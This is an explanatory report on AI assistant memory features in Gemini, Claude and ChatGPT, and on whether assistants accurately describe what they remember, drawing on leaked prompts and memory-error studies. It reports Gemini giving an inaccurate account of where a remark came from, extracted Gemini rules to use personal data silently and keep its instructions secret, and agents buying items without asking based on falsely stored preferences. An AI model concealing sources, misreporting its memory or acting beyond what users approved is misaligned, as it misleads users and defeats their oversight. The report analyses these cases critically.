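The example is a good reason to check each claim in JakaJancar's trace separately. The claim that Gemini had a source for the detail is well supported, because Gemini named Alembic before anyone asked about sources. spijdar's text partly supports the claim that a rule prevented Gemini from revealing the source. Nothing outside the trace supports the idea that Gemini intended to deceive him, and a model could use the word "divulge" without that intention.

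The displayed text may be a rewritten version of the model's reasoning. On a page about personalization, Google describes a "summary" from its thinking model that can show users when Gemini used their personal context. If the software rewrote the reasoning for display, some of the wording could come from that step.

Google therefore offers the trace as a way to check for memory use, and in JakaJancar's case it showed more accurately than the reply whether a source existed. It isn't reliable in general, because a trace can omit the influence of a stored fact as easily as a reply can.

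One commenter suggested that Gemini answered wrongly because some products remove old traces from the conversation to save space. Without the trace from its first answer, Gemini couldn't have reported why it had mentioned Alembic. But if his prompt resembled spijdar's, it still contained the fact about Alembic, and Gemini could have said where it was stored.

Google (2026) lists model thinking steps, chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the data it collects from Gemini users. Google could probably have compared the full reasoning with the prompt if it had kept both. One commenter asked the company for a candid explanation, but none appears in the discussion.

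### The prompt published in May 2026

mkaramuk (2026), in *Gemini System Prompt*, published a much longer set of rules on May 21, 2026. Before using any stored fact, the model has to work through several steps. It decides whether personal data would improve the answer, as it might for recommendations, advice or planning. It then keeps only facts related to the question, without carrying preferences from one area of life to another. A list of sensitive subjects, including health, religion, immigration status and trade union membership, is off limits unless the user explicitly asks.

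The "Invisible Incorporation" step requires the model to work the facts into its answer without citing them, to "mimic natural human familiarity". The model may not use phrases such as "Based on" or "You've mentioned". It also may not mention where the data came from unless the user asks "and/or the data is Sensitive". The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether the model should name the source of a sensitive fact without being asked.

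| Subject | Text posted in November 2025 | Text posted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the model may use stored facts | If the user asks for background or names user_context | Whenever they would improve the answer |
| Naming the source | Raw chats may not serve as justification for a reply | Allowed if the user asks |
| Sensitive facts | The analysis discards them | Only at the user's explicit request |
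| Corrections and requests to forget | Binding commands in the raw text of past chats | A ledger of corrections that silently override older data |

The last row suggests that the older data stays available alongside the corrections, since a correction has nothing to override otherwise.

Under the 2026 rules, Gemini could have answered JakaJancar truthfully, because he was asking for the source of the remark. But he would probably never have asked. The rules ban the kind of sentence that alerted him, and a final checklist requires the model to rewrite any reply that contains one. Gemini might have assumed in its answer that he knew Alembic, without mentioning that he had used it.

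The prompt also bars Gemini from discussing its instructions under any circumstances. If a user asks, Gemini is allowed to say that a fact came from an earlier chat, but not that it was instructed not to mention the source unless asked.

Commenters disagreed about whether the text was real. One called it a hallucination because it had no safety rules, and another answered that Google applies Gemini's safety controls outside the prompt. Better evidence comes from another Gemini prompt, which Coxxs (2026) published four days later. It has the same sentence about keeping the instructions secret and the same long rules on follow-up questions. Gemini is unlikely to have invented the same text for two users, so the shared passages are probably real, unless one text derives from the other. But the detailed rules on personal data appear only in mkaramuk's version, while Coxxs's just tells the model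 to consider what it knows about the user. Google may add the detailed rules only for some accounts or settings, or the model may have made them up.

### Google's account of how users can check

Google has long described ways for users to see when Gemini draws on memory. When recall of past chats launched in February 2025, 9to5Google quoted the company as saying that replies "may indicate" in a list of sources when they used past chats. Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, which lists these settings under "Personal context", describes a "Your saved info" label that usually appears below replies that drew on saved facts. Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays the label by mistake. Because the label only "usually" appears, a reply without it may still have drawn on saved facts.

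The newer feature, Personal Intelligence, draws on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats. Google promises in *Personal Intelligence* that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and that users can ask if it doesn't. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, gives the wording of such a question, "Did you use any info from past chats". Because this question names past chats directly, a model following a literal rule would have less room to misread it than it had with JakaJancar's question.

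The promise to explain sources without being asked conflicts with the prompt mkaramuk published, which requires silence. The prompt may be inauthentic or out of date, or the web page may describe a hope more than a rule. Both the web page and the prompt allow Gemini to answer when the user asks, but in the Alembic case it failed to do so correctly. No published test has measured how often Gemini now answers such questions correctly.

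Users can check whether Gemini used memory without relying on its description of itself. Google's help page for Personal Intelligence describes an option called "Try without personalization", which regenerates the reply without stored data. If JakaJancar had been able to do this and the mention of Alembic had vanished, memory would have been the likely source. Replies vary anyway, so settling it would take several attempts. Users can also turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, although Gemini can still use anything that appeared earlier in that chat. The chat may still go into the user's activity record and influence other conversations.

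Google tells users who want to remove a fact that came from a connected app to delete every chat that mentions the fact and disconnect the app. Either step alone can leave Gemini with a copy, and OpenAI's advice for ChatGPT also requires more than one action. Google doesn't list asking Gemini to forget as a step. Changes to data in a connected app, such as deleting an email, may take days to affect Gemini.

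Google has also kept changing the feature names and the places where memory works. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that the past-chats setting, by then called "Memory", would come to the UK, on by default. MemoryPlugin's *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, from a company that sells a rival memory tool, lists the UK among the places with no Gemini memory. The company has probably confused the setting with Personal Intelligence, which Google does exclude there. An assistant could make the same mistake. "I don't remember your past chats" would be correct for a user signed in with a work account, but not if the same person switched to a personal account with memory on. If the prompt doesn't identify the kind of account, Gemini can't determine which answer applies.

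## Claude's changing memory design and what it is told to say

Google's rules for Gemini's memory became public only through its users. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt and dates each change to Claude's memory, so Claude's memory design is the easiest of the three assistants' to follow over time. Claude's memory had three designs within eleven months. The sentence "I don't remember our earlier conversations" was true for some users, false for others, and for many true only until Claude ran a search.

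### Three designs in eleven months

Claude's first memory feature searched old chats. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it reached the Max, Team and Enterprise plans on August 11, 2025. A month later, Willison's *Claude Memory* (2025) described the design, building on an analysis by Shlok Khemani. Every chat started with no profile of the user and no record of recent conversations. Claude could read old chats only by calling conversation_search, which found them by content, or recent_chats, which listed them by time, optionally within a chosen period. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the wording of the tool descriptions.

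The day before Willison's post, Anthropic had given Team accounts a different feature, the daily summary that its software put into every new chat. Willison added a note calling this a "slightly confusing twist". He couldn't try the feature because his subscription didn't include it.

| Date | Change | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2025 | Search of past chats | Max, Team, Enterprise |
| September 11, 2025 | Daily summary | Team |
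| September 18, 2025 | Daily summary | Enterprise |
| October 23, 2025 | Daily summary | Max, then Pro over two weeks |
| March 2, 2026 | Daily summary | Free |
| July 10, 2026 | Individual entries replace the summary | Most users, gradually |
| August 25, 2026 | Users can edit the entries, now listed as topics | On by default for Free, Pro and Max, off by default for Team and Enterprise |

If Claude had said on September 12, 2025, that it had no memory of past chats, the statement would have been true for a Free user. For a Max subscriber, it would have been true only until Claude searched those chats, and for a Team member who already had a memory summary, it would have been false.

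Under the 2026 design, Claude "reads and updates" the entries during a conversation. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the prompt contains every entry from the start or Claude has to open some with a tool. The company promises that if a user mentions a moved deadline, the next conversation "already knows", which suggests that the entries are there from the start.

Anthropic expected the move to lose some information. On its help page in August 2026, it told people who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory and paste it back, highlighting the missing part. Users had to notice the gap themselves, because Claude's new prompt presumably contained nothing from the old summary to compare with. In late November a small number of Team and Enterprise organizations still had the summary, so both designs were in use.

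### When the denial is true

| What the user has | "I don't remember our earlier conversations", in a new chat |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor memory | True |
| Search only | True until Claude searches |
| Daily summary and search | False for what the summary covers, and true until a search for newer chats |
| Topics and search | False for anything Claude saved, and true until a search for the rest |
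| Topics only | False for anything Claude saved, and true for the rest |

The last row describes the Free plan, since Anthropic limits search to paying users. On that plan, Claude may have a user's profession in memory but be unable to look up the conversation in which she mentioned it. Claude could then accurately tell her "I can't open our old chats," but it would be wrong to say "I don't know anything about you."

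Subscribers can recreate the 2025 design by pausing memory and leaving search on. Since autumn 2026 they can also switch memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. In that chat Claude uses no memories, saves nothing and doesn't search past chats, so its denial of having memory is true. The chat stays in the user's history, though, and Claude can find it later from another conversation. On the website, a crossed-out memory icon beside the title marks these chats.

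A search from an ordinary chat doesn't reach conversations inside a project. In August 2026 each project also had a separate memory, so Claude could truthfully tell a user that nothing from her project was available outside it. By late November Claude could use what it had saved in a project in chats outside it, unless the user turned this off on the project's page. That statement was therefore false by default, although search still didn't reach project conversations.

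Claude's memory also leaves out some subjects by default, including health, religion and politics. If a subscriber discussed a diagnosis last month, Claude may have no topic about it. But Anthropic's help page doesn't exclude such conversations from search, so "I have nothing about your health" could be true of Claude's topics but not of what it could find by searching.

Whether Claude can truthfully promise to remember or forget something depends on its memory rules. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request, and Anthropic says that Claude will tell the user so. People who opt in to sensitive topics see a notice each time Claude saves one. Older versions of the mobile app don't show the notice or save anything sensitive, so "I'll remember your allergy" could be false there but true on the website. If a user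 asks Claude to forget something, the change applies from the next conversation, so "I've forgotten that" is premature in the current one.

### The list of switches in the published prompt

Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. The published prompts have mentioned memory for only part of the time the feature has existed. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the Spanish edition of a page whose prompts are in English, has two versions of that model's prompt. The November 24, 2025 version does not mention memory, although paying users already had it. The January 18, 2026 version adds a list of features that users can turn on and off, including "Search and reference past chats" and "generate memory from chat history".

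Opus 4.5's reliable knowledge ended in May 2025, before Claude had either feature. For those eight weeks, anything it got right about its own memory probably came from parts of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish.

The list has barely changed since. It appears in the November 9, 2026 prompts in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had replaced the summary with topics and renamed the switch "Generate memory from chats". The prompts still use the switch's old name and don't mention pausing, sensitive topics or the switch for a single chat.

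The list of settings Claude receives doesn't show which ones are on. It is the same for a user who has memory on, one who paused it an hour ago and one whose employer has disabled it. Claude can use the list to tell them that a memory setting exists, but not whether their memory is on.

The published rules for Opus 4.8 partly allow for this. They state that Claude's knowledge of the product "ends here", and that Claude should answer account questions by saying it doesn't know and giving the address of the support site. This should cover a question like "Is my memory on?"

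Claude may get different instructions when web search is on. In *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, which compares two extracted prompts that Anthropic hasn't confirmed, Claude has to search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about the company's products. Claude could then explain what pausing memory does in more detail than the published prompt allows, but the documentation wouldn't include the user's own setting.

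Commenting on an earlier Claude prompt, Willison wrote that users will ask models about themselves even though this is still "mostly a bad idea", so it helps to give the model a few facts. When he asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through Anthropic's developer API, where the published prompt doesn't apply, it described itself only in general terms as Claude, made by Anthropic. Even its version number seems to have come from the prompt rather than the weights, which don't contain a user's memory settings either.

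### The memory section that Anthropic doesn't publish

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that the company doesn't release. None of the published prompts from November 2026 contains stored facts about a user, a section on how to use them, or a notice that memory is off.

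Claude almost certainly receives memory instructions that are not in its published system prompt. In September 2026, Willison noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet Claude could still describe detailed rules for it. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) quotes Claude's explanation that its core prompt "is followed by a series of feature- and tool-specific blocks", which depend on what is enabled in the session. Claude's examples included "memory system notes" and "past-chats tools".

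A model's account of its own prompt is usually weak evidence, but this one is more credible because Claude was describing text it could read and Anthropic confirms that the published version isn't the only one. Willison accepted the account. Extracted prompts from early 2026, also unconfirmed, have a section on the past-chat tools and a separate block for the user's memories. Anyone who checked Claude's statements only against the published prompt would have wrongly concluded that Claude had invented the rules for ending a conversation.

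How Anthropic tells Claude to mention memories is therefore not public. The published Opus 4.8 prompt has one related rule, which says Claude should not attribute its behavior to its system prompt "or internal mechanics", because users can't see these and find such remarks confusing. Anthropic's example of a bad sentence is "the file is on disk instead of in my context window". If Claude applied this rule broadly, it might avoid saying "that came from your saved topics", which a user checking a memory needs to hear. The rule doesn't require Claude to deny having a source, and it is much milder than the rules in Gemini's extracted prompts. The Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date doesn't have this rule.

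No confirmed copy of an off-notice for Claude has turned up either. If Anthropic simply omits the memory block when memory is off, Claude has to work out the reason from a gap. If there is a notice, its exact wording matters, because memory can be missing from a chat for several reasons:

| Why the chat contains no memories | Whether Anthropic still stores any |
|---|---|
| Claude hasn't saved anything yet | No |
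| The user paused memory | Yes |
| The user reset memory | No |
| The user turned memory off for this chat | Yes, if Claude saved any before |
| An organization's owner turned memory off | Yes, under the rules of late November 2026 |

"I'm not using any memories in this chat" is true in every row. "I have no memories of you" is misleading in three rows, because the entries still exist and may come back. A notice that memory was off would be enough to justify the first statement, but the second would need a notice that nothing was stored as well.

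The last row changed within three months. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic warned that turning memory off for an organization would permanently delete everyone's entries at once. Under the later version of the page, the entries stay and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on, but employees can't view or delete them in the meantime. If Claude had still followed the August rule in November, it would have wrongly told an employee that her company's decision had erased her entries.

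### The instruction to search before denying

By April 2026 Anthropic's published system prompt included a rule aimed at false denials, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as memory or past conversations, Claude must call tool_search, a tool that looks for other tools the product hasn't loaded yet. Claude may tell the user that it lacks access only if that search turns up no suitable tool.

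The prompts from November 2026 state the same requirement less bluntly. They add that Claude's visible list of tools is incomplete and may leave out tools for "past-conversation detail." If a user mentions "my team" and Claude has no record of which team that is, Claude should look for a suitable tool before asking.

When the search tool isn't already loaded, an answer about an old chat takes several steps:

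1. Claude recognizes that the question depends on an earlier conversation.
2. It calls tool_search and finds the tool for searching past chats.
3. It calls that tool with a query or a period of time.
4. Anthropic's software returns matching passages and adds them to the prompt.
5. Claude writes the answer from those passages.

A denial can come from a failure at any of the first four. Claude may take "my team" as a figure of speech, skip the lookup, or search for "deadline" when the user had written "due date". In 2025, if Claude didn't see the two search tools in its list, it could reasonably say it couldn't search. Once Anthropic began holding some tools back, a tool's absence from the list was no longer good evidence that Claude couldn't use it.

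Anthropic probably wrote the rule because Claude had been denying abilities it had, though this is an inference from the instruction. The company has published no figures on how often Claude wrongly denied access before or after April 2026. Willison's list of the tools available to him that month, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, includes both search tools and tool_search.

### What a visible search can show

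Willison argued for Claude's original design because the user can see "exactly when and how it is accessing previous context". He found the effects of ChatGPT's automatic memory hard to predict. He also often started a new chat to escape a bad line of reasoning, such as repeated failed attempts to fix a bug, and Claude's original design let him do that because each chat began blank.

A visible search is a useful check on the assistant's claims, but the check became weaker when Anthropic added memory that is present without a search:

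| What the user sees | If Claude has search only | If Claude also has a summary or topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude refers to an old chat after a search | It read passages from old chats | The same |
| Claude refers to an old chat without a search | It guessed, or the user mentioned that chat in this one | It may be using a stored fact |
| Claude says it remembers nothing, after a search | The search found nothing | The same, and no stored fact seemed relevant |
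| Claude says it remembers nothing, without a search | It didn't look | It didn't look, and no stored fact seemed relevant |

With search only, the second row is a good test for invented memories. If Claude says a user once asked about sailing but hasn't run a search, she can dismiss the claim unless she mentioned sailing in the same chat. With topics, she also has to open the settings page before dismissing the claim.

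In August 2026, Anthropic promised on its help page to link to the original chats when Claude "references previous conversations". The November version adds "through search", so a fact that comes from a topic has no such link, although the user can read, edit or delete the topic.

The main drawback of the search design is that a search runs only if Claude calls it, whereas a stored summary works even if Claude doesn't recognize the need for one. Willison described memory in the 2025 version as something the user explicitly invokes, which leaves part of the work to people who know the feature exists. Users who think assistants forget everything between chats won't ask for a search, but those who know about the tool can see that no search ran and ask for one.

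Claude with search alone may wrongly deny having talked with a user before, but the user can catch the error on the screen. An assistant with stored facts in every prompt makes that mistake less often, but the facts can affect answers on unrelated subjects, as Pulipaka and colleagues found, without any sign that they did. Search clearly makes it easier to judge whether an assistant's claim about its memory is true. However, it apparently wasn't convenient enough for everyday use, since Anthropic began adding summaries within a month.

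Anthropic also tried to keep the summary open to inspection. Dataconomy's *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* (2025) reported that the company called the feature "fully transparent", with an "actual synthesis" instead of the "vague summaries" on other platforms. Companies can have reasons to hide what their assistants record about users. Willison's *9 posts tagged "llm-memory"* includes a remark by Mikhail Parakhin about Bing, Microsoft's search engine. His team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it".

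A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a conversation never happened. Claude can't find incognito chats or, from an ordinary chat, anything inside a project. Anthropic also designed it not to search chats in which it used bank accounts linked through its Personal Finance feature. Companies that manage their own encryption keys on an Enterprise plan can't use the search at all. If a user discussed her mortgage in a chat that used her linked accounts and later asks whether she ever mentioned it, Claude could accurately say that it searched and found nothing, but not that they had never discussed it.

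Reliable reports of Claude misdescribing its own memory are scarce. In the journalist's test with the planted favorite author, Claude's final answer was consistent with its settings page, unlike ChatGPT's. One test on one account can't show that Claude is more accurate in general, and reports may be scarce for other reasons. Free users had no memory feature until March 2026, and nobody has published anything about Claude like the long forum threads in which ChatGPT users compared its confirmations with the settings list.

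## Asking an assistant to list everything it has stored

Users can read Claude's stored memories on a settings page. Someone moving to Claude from ChatGPT or Gemini needs the old assistant's stored memories as text, and since March 2026 Anthropic has recommended asking that assistant for them.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to move memories from another assistant to Claude. The user copies a prompt that Anthropic wrote, sends it to the old assistant and pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries. Willison (2026) reproduced the prompt on March 1 and remarked that the import feature "is a prompt". Impress Watch (2026) reported Anthropic's March 2 announcement. Google's import tool, announced later that month, works in much the same way.

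In the prompt, the user says they are moving to another service and need to "export my data". They ask for every stored memory and any context the assistant has learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible and with the date of each entry if there is one. They tell the assistant not to "summarize, group, or omit" anything, and to end by confirming whether the list is complete.

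### A self-description in the form of an export

In an ordinary data export, a program copies each record from a store to a file, and it can count the records in both and report a mismatch. The ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues collected under the GDPR were exports of this kind. The import prompt instead goes to the language model, which writes a reply from whatever text it has been given. The reply looks like an export, with a code block and dates in brackets, but no program has compared it with the store. Anthropic suggests that users whose old service can generate files also ask for the list as a file, but the model would write that file's contents too.

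Anthropic tells people leaving Claude that they can either open the memory panel in settings or ask Claude in a chat to write out its memories "verbatim". The panel is the better source, because its contents don't depend on what the model writes. After an import, a button opens a new chat with the question "What did you learn about me?" This uses one model-written description of memory to check another, though users can also review the new entries in the panel.

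Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate imported memories. It also warns that Claude may drop personal details, because Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work. The page has no warning that the old assistant's list may be wrong.

### What a model can and cannot supply

A model can list every stored item only if the memory setting is on and the product has put every item in its prompt, as with a short list of saved notes. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* includes a step for checking ChatGPT's "Enable Memory" setting. A user who skips this step with memory off could get an empty or invented list, even though the notes are still on OpenAI's servers.

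Anthropic's prompt also names subjects to cover, including location, job, family, interests, and programming languages. This helps a model avoid overlooking facts it has stored. But it may also lead a model with nothing stored about a subject, such as the user's family, to guess from a weak hint.

The request for exact words does not distinguish what the user typed from what the memory system stored. ChatGPT usually wrote its saved notes itself, mostly without being asked, so their wording is rarely the user's. The model can copy a note, but it can reproduce the user's own sentence only if the prompt also contains the original message, as ChatGPT's did for recent chats in 2025. Anthropic's sentence for exporting memories from Claude avoids the problem by asking for them as they appear in memory.

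Dates are harder to interpret. DeepakNess (2026), a blogger, ran the prompt in Gemini and was surprised by a number of the entries. Two of the three quoted in the post, about using a Mac and owning a Raspberry Pi computer, are dated March 1, 2026. The third, about an automation tool, is dated February 15. The post was up by March 3, so March 1 could be the day of the chats, the day Google's software last updated its summary, or roughly the day DeepakNess sent the prompt. A model usually has the current date in its prompt and may use it if it has no other. Anthropic's wording, "if available", lets the model omit the date, but an entry with the wrong date looks the same as one with the right date.

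Finally, the user may ask the assistant to confirm that it has left nothing out. The model can check its list against the memory block in its prompt, so "I've listed every note I can see in this chat" could be accurate. It can't confirm "That is everything stored about you" because it hasn't read the database.

#### When past chats are only searchable

When a Claude subscriber has paused memory but left search on, Claude's prompt contains no stored entries to list. If she sends the import prompt, Claude can search her old chats for each subject and write new entries from what it finds. Each entry's date would be the date of a conversation. A second run with different search terms could produce a different list.

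An assistant that relies on search to recall past conversations can't list everything it has stored, because a search returns only the passages that match a query, and no single query matches everything a person has said about herself. Claude could accurately say that it has no list of memories to copy, then give the passages it found by searching for work, family and hobbies.

### Two sources of an invented memory

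Something the user never said can appear on the list in two ways. The model may make it up while writing the list, or it may correctly copy an entry that the memory system stored earlier. During the January 2025 fault, for example, ChatGPT stored a note that a user played the piano by ear, although the user didn't play. An accurate list would have included that note.

If the settings page shows the full store, a user can check whether a false entry in the assistant's list appears there. If it doesn't, the model made it up, and correcting the model in conversation is enough. If it does, the entry will come back until the user deletes it from the store.

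### How often memory systems store what nobody said

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems that developers can add to their own assistants, not the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Language models wrote long conversations for 20 invented people. These conversations contain 14,948 labeled memory points, such as a preference or a change of job, and 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark gave support, and the user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark. Eight human annotators checked 700 sessions from these conversations and judged 95.7% of the labeled items correct.

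The researchers fed each system the conversations in order. After each one they read out what it had stored, and GPT-4o compared the entries with the labels. The three measures that matter most here are:

```
recall     = labeled memories stored correctly / labeled memories that should be stored
accuracy   = total score of the stored entries / number of stored entries
resistance = distractors not stored / all distractors
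```

The table gives the results for the shorter version of the test, with resistance converted to the share of distractors each system stored. Zep, the sixth system, has no scores because it has no function for reading out the entries from a session.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% |
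| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% |

MemOS found the most real facts and stored the most false ones. Memobase avoided most distractors, but it stored very little overall. In the longer version, Chen and colleagues added unrelated questions and answers until each person's history reached about a million tokens, and MemOS stored 71% of the distractors. Stored entries that matched a labeled memory were usually right (86% to 92% in the shorter version), so most of the lost accuracy came from entries that matched no label.

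These figures don't measure ChatGPT's error rate. The researchers, several of whom had helped build MemOS, planted the distractors to cause mistakes. Dash and colleagues found far fewer unsupported notes in real ChatGPT histories, but the products and scoring methods differ too much to say how much of the gap comes from the distractors. HaluMem is mainly useful for showing that a memory system can treat the assistant's own words as facts about the user.

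#### Kinds of false entry

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, sort the errors a system can make when it writes to memory. These are the illustrations they give:

| What the user said | What the system stored | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a job | Senior PM at Google | Fabricated entry |
| Stressed at work lately | Has an anxiety disorder | Unjustified inference stored as fact |
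| Allergic to shellfish, carries an EpiPen | Mildly sensitive to shellfish | Distorted detail |
| Lived in Berlin, then moved to Amsterdam | Lives in Berlin | Missed update |
| Vegetarian for ten years | Nothing | Missing memory |

The first two are invented memories in the strict sense. The second is harder for the user to dispute because she did make a related remark about stress, which a model could cite if asked to justify the entry.

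The researchers also sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave in a test on long conversations and had GPT-5.2 trace each one to its origin. Some of the questions had no answer in the conversation, so the systems should have declined to answer them. GPT-5.2 traced 97.7% of the errors on these questions to the writing stage. Human checkers agreed with its detailed labels 93% of the time.

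The 97.7% figure is probably too high. For these questions, GPT-5.2 looked first for any stored entry that "could plausibly" have led to the wrong answer, even a loosely related one, and considered later causes only if it found none. If a model made up an answer and its memory held a vaguely similar note, the mistake would count as a writing error. The figure is also a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't show what share of stored entries is false.

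Ha and colleagues then built a system that stores facts, events and rules of behavior separately and checks each extraction before saving it. It reached 89.5% accuracy on HaluMem, where the best earlier system had 61.9%. But they used different models from the earlier tests, both to run the system and to score it. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the data, the accuracy was 74.5%. The system took 17.8 seconds on average to write ten entries, against about 0.2 seconds for MemOS. The number of false entries therefore depends partly on how much time a company is willing to spend on checking.

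#### Suggestions the user never accepted

HaluMem's distractors are false statements about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies proposals, where the assistant suggests a standing arrangement and the user may or may not agree. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the conversation, the user tells it to make that the default, and in another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans.

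The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios for ten invented people and spread them through histories of 18 sessions over several months. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, later revises it or limits it to certain situations, and in the fifth the assistant never makes it. The researchers replayed the histories to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models. A DeepSeek model then inspected the agents' stored records.

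| Agent and model | Accepted proposals stored | Ignored proposals stored | Stored ignored proposals recorded as confirmed | All ignored proposals recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The fourth column shows the study's headline result. Of the stored proposals that users had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed information or user facts. Multiplying this share by the third column gives the last column, the share of all ignored proposals that ended up as supposed facts, which ranges from 19% to 63%. OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones. It extracts facts one turn at a time and cannot record whether a user agreed to something.

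In a related experiment with LangMem, a separate memory system, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user then asked when her passport expired. LangMem stored that she preferred author-narrated audiobooks. All four models that Chen and colleagues tested then bought an audiobook on that basis without asking her, and one described the choice as "per your preference". If she had asked for a list of what was stored about her, an accurate list would have included this preference.

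Users often ignore an assistant's proposals. In a sample of 395 proposals from WildChat, a public chat log, users neither acknowledged nor built on 24.3% and explicitly accepted only 7.3%. Most often (41.3%), they carried on with the proposed activity without saying yes, which makes it hard for even a careful system to decide what to store.

The study is limited because its conversations were synthetic and the researchers had to switch on OpenJarvis's memory, which is off by default. The main human check of the auditing method also used a different model, GPT-5-mini. Its judgments of whether a user had accepted a proposal agreed well with human annotators' judgments (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The values in the fourth column are so high in all four rows that a few auditing mistakes wouldn't change the finding.

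### Whether a model can tell its own words from the user's

A model that makes up an entry while writing a list could in principle catch the mistake by checking whether the information came from its prompt. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the similar human ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a human test of this ability for language models.

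In half of the trials, the model receives a pair of words and repeats the second, and in the other half it receives only the first word and makes up a second. It then says whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six models were all open models that the researchers could run themselves: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

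When the question came right after each pair, the models identified their own words 100% of the time, since they had just written them. Their accuracy on the words they had been given ranged from 47.9%, about chance, for the smallest model to 100%. Many of these errors occurred because a model had earlier written a different word instead of copying the given one.

In a second experiment, the models went through a block of ten or twenty pairs before being asked about sources. Some runs also included feedback on whether each answer was right.

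| Condition | Own words identified | Given words identified |
|---|---|---|
| Question after a delay, no feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Question after a delay, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Average of both | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Without feedback, the models attributed about 62% of their own words to an outside source. Guessing would give 50%, so they leaned towards answering "external". Most models also scored near 0 without feedback on d′, a measure of how well a model separates its own words from given ones, where 0 means it can't tell them apart. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 with ten pairs and 1.62 with twenty. Longer lists also made the models miscopy given words more often. Feedback removed the lean towards "external" on average, but it caused more miscopying, and one Gemma model began giving systematically reversed answers.

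In the delayed test, Ranjan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's confidence and whether its answer was right, after controlling for the model and the conditions.

The result is surprising because the earlier exchange should still have been in the context window, where a model could look back at it. The task is hard partly because the model wrote every second word in its own turn, even when it was copying, so it had to check whether the word also appeared in the previous message. The researchers also left the context length at their software's default, so some early pairs may have dropped out in the longest runs.

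Listing memories is closer to the immediate test, where the models did better, because saved notes usually sit together under a heading and can be copied. The six models are also smaller and older than the ones behind current assistants. The researchers list the small range of models, the very simple material and the single setting for randomness as limitations. None of these studies tried the import prompt on a commercial assistant, so they don't show how often it produces invented entries.

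The study is most relevant to the request for "any context you've learned about me". If a user sends the prompt at the end of a long conversation, the model has to separate what the user said from what it suggested. This is roughly the delayed test with much longer texts. An assistant that proposed a trip to Lisbon forty messages ago might list Lisbon among the user's plans. Sending the prompt in a new chat avoids this error, unless a memory feature has brought in the model's earlier suggestions.

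### Scoring one list

Suppose a product has stored five notes about a user, and she sends the import prompt. The product includes only some of the notes with each message, and this time it leaves out the one about Portuguese.

| Entry | In the store? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian | Yes | Yes |
| Has a daughter named Mia | Yes | Yes |
| Works as a nurse | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers short answers | Yes | Yes |
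| Is learning Portuguese | Yes | No |
| Enjoys cooking | No | Yes |
| Lives in Chicago | No | Yes |

The list has six entries, and four of them match stored notes. Precision is the share of the list that is correct, and recall is the share of the store that reached the list:

```
precision = 4 / 6 ≈ 67%
recall    = 4 / 5 = 80%
```

Both calculations need the column of stored notes, which the user doesn't have if she relies on the assistant. She can reject "Lives in Chicago" if she lives elsewhere. But "Enjoys cooking" may be true of her, so she would have no reason to suspect that it isn't stored. A stored note that the assistant leaves out is the hardest error to notice, because nothing in the list shows that it's missing.

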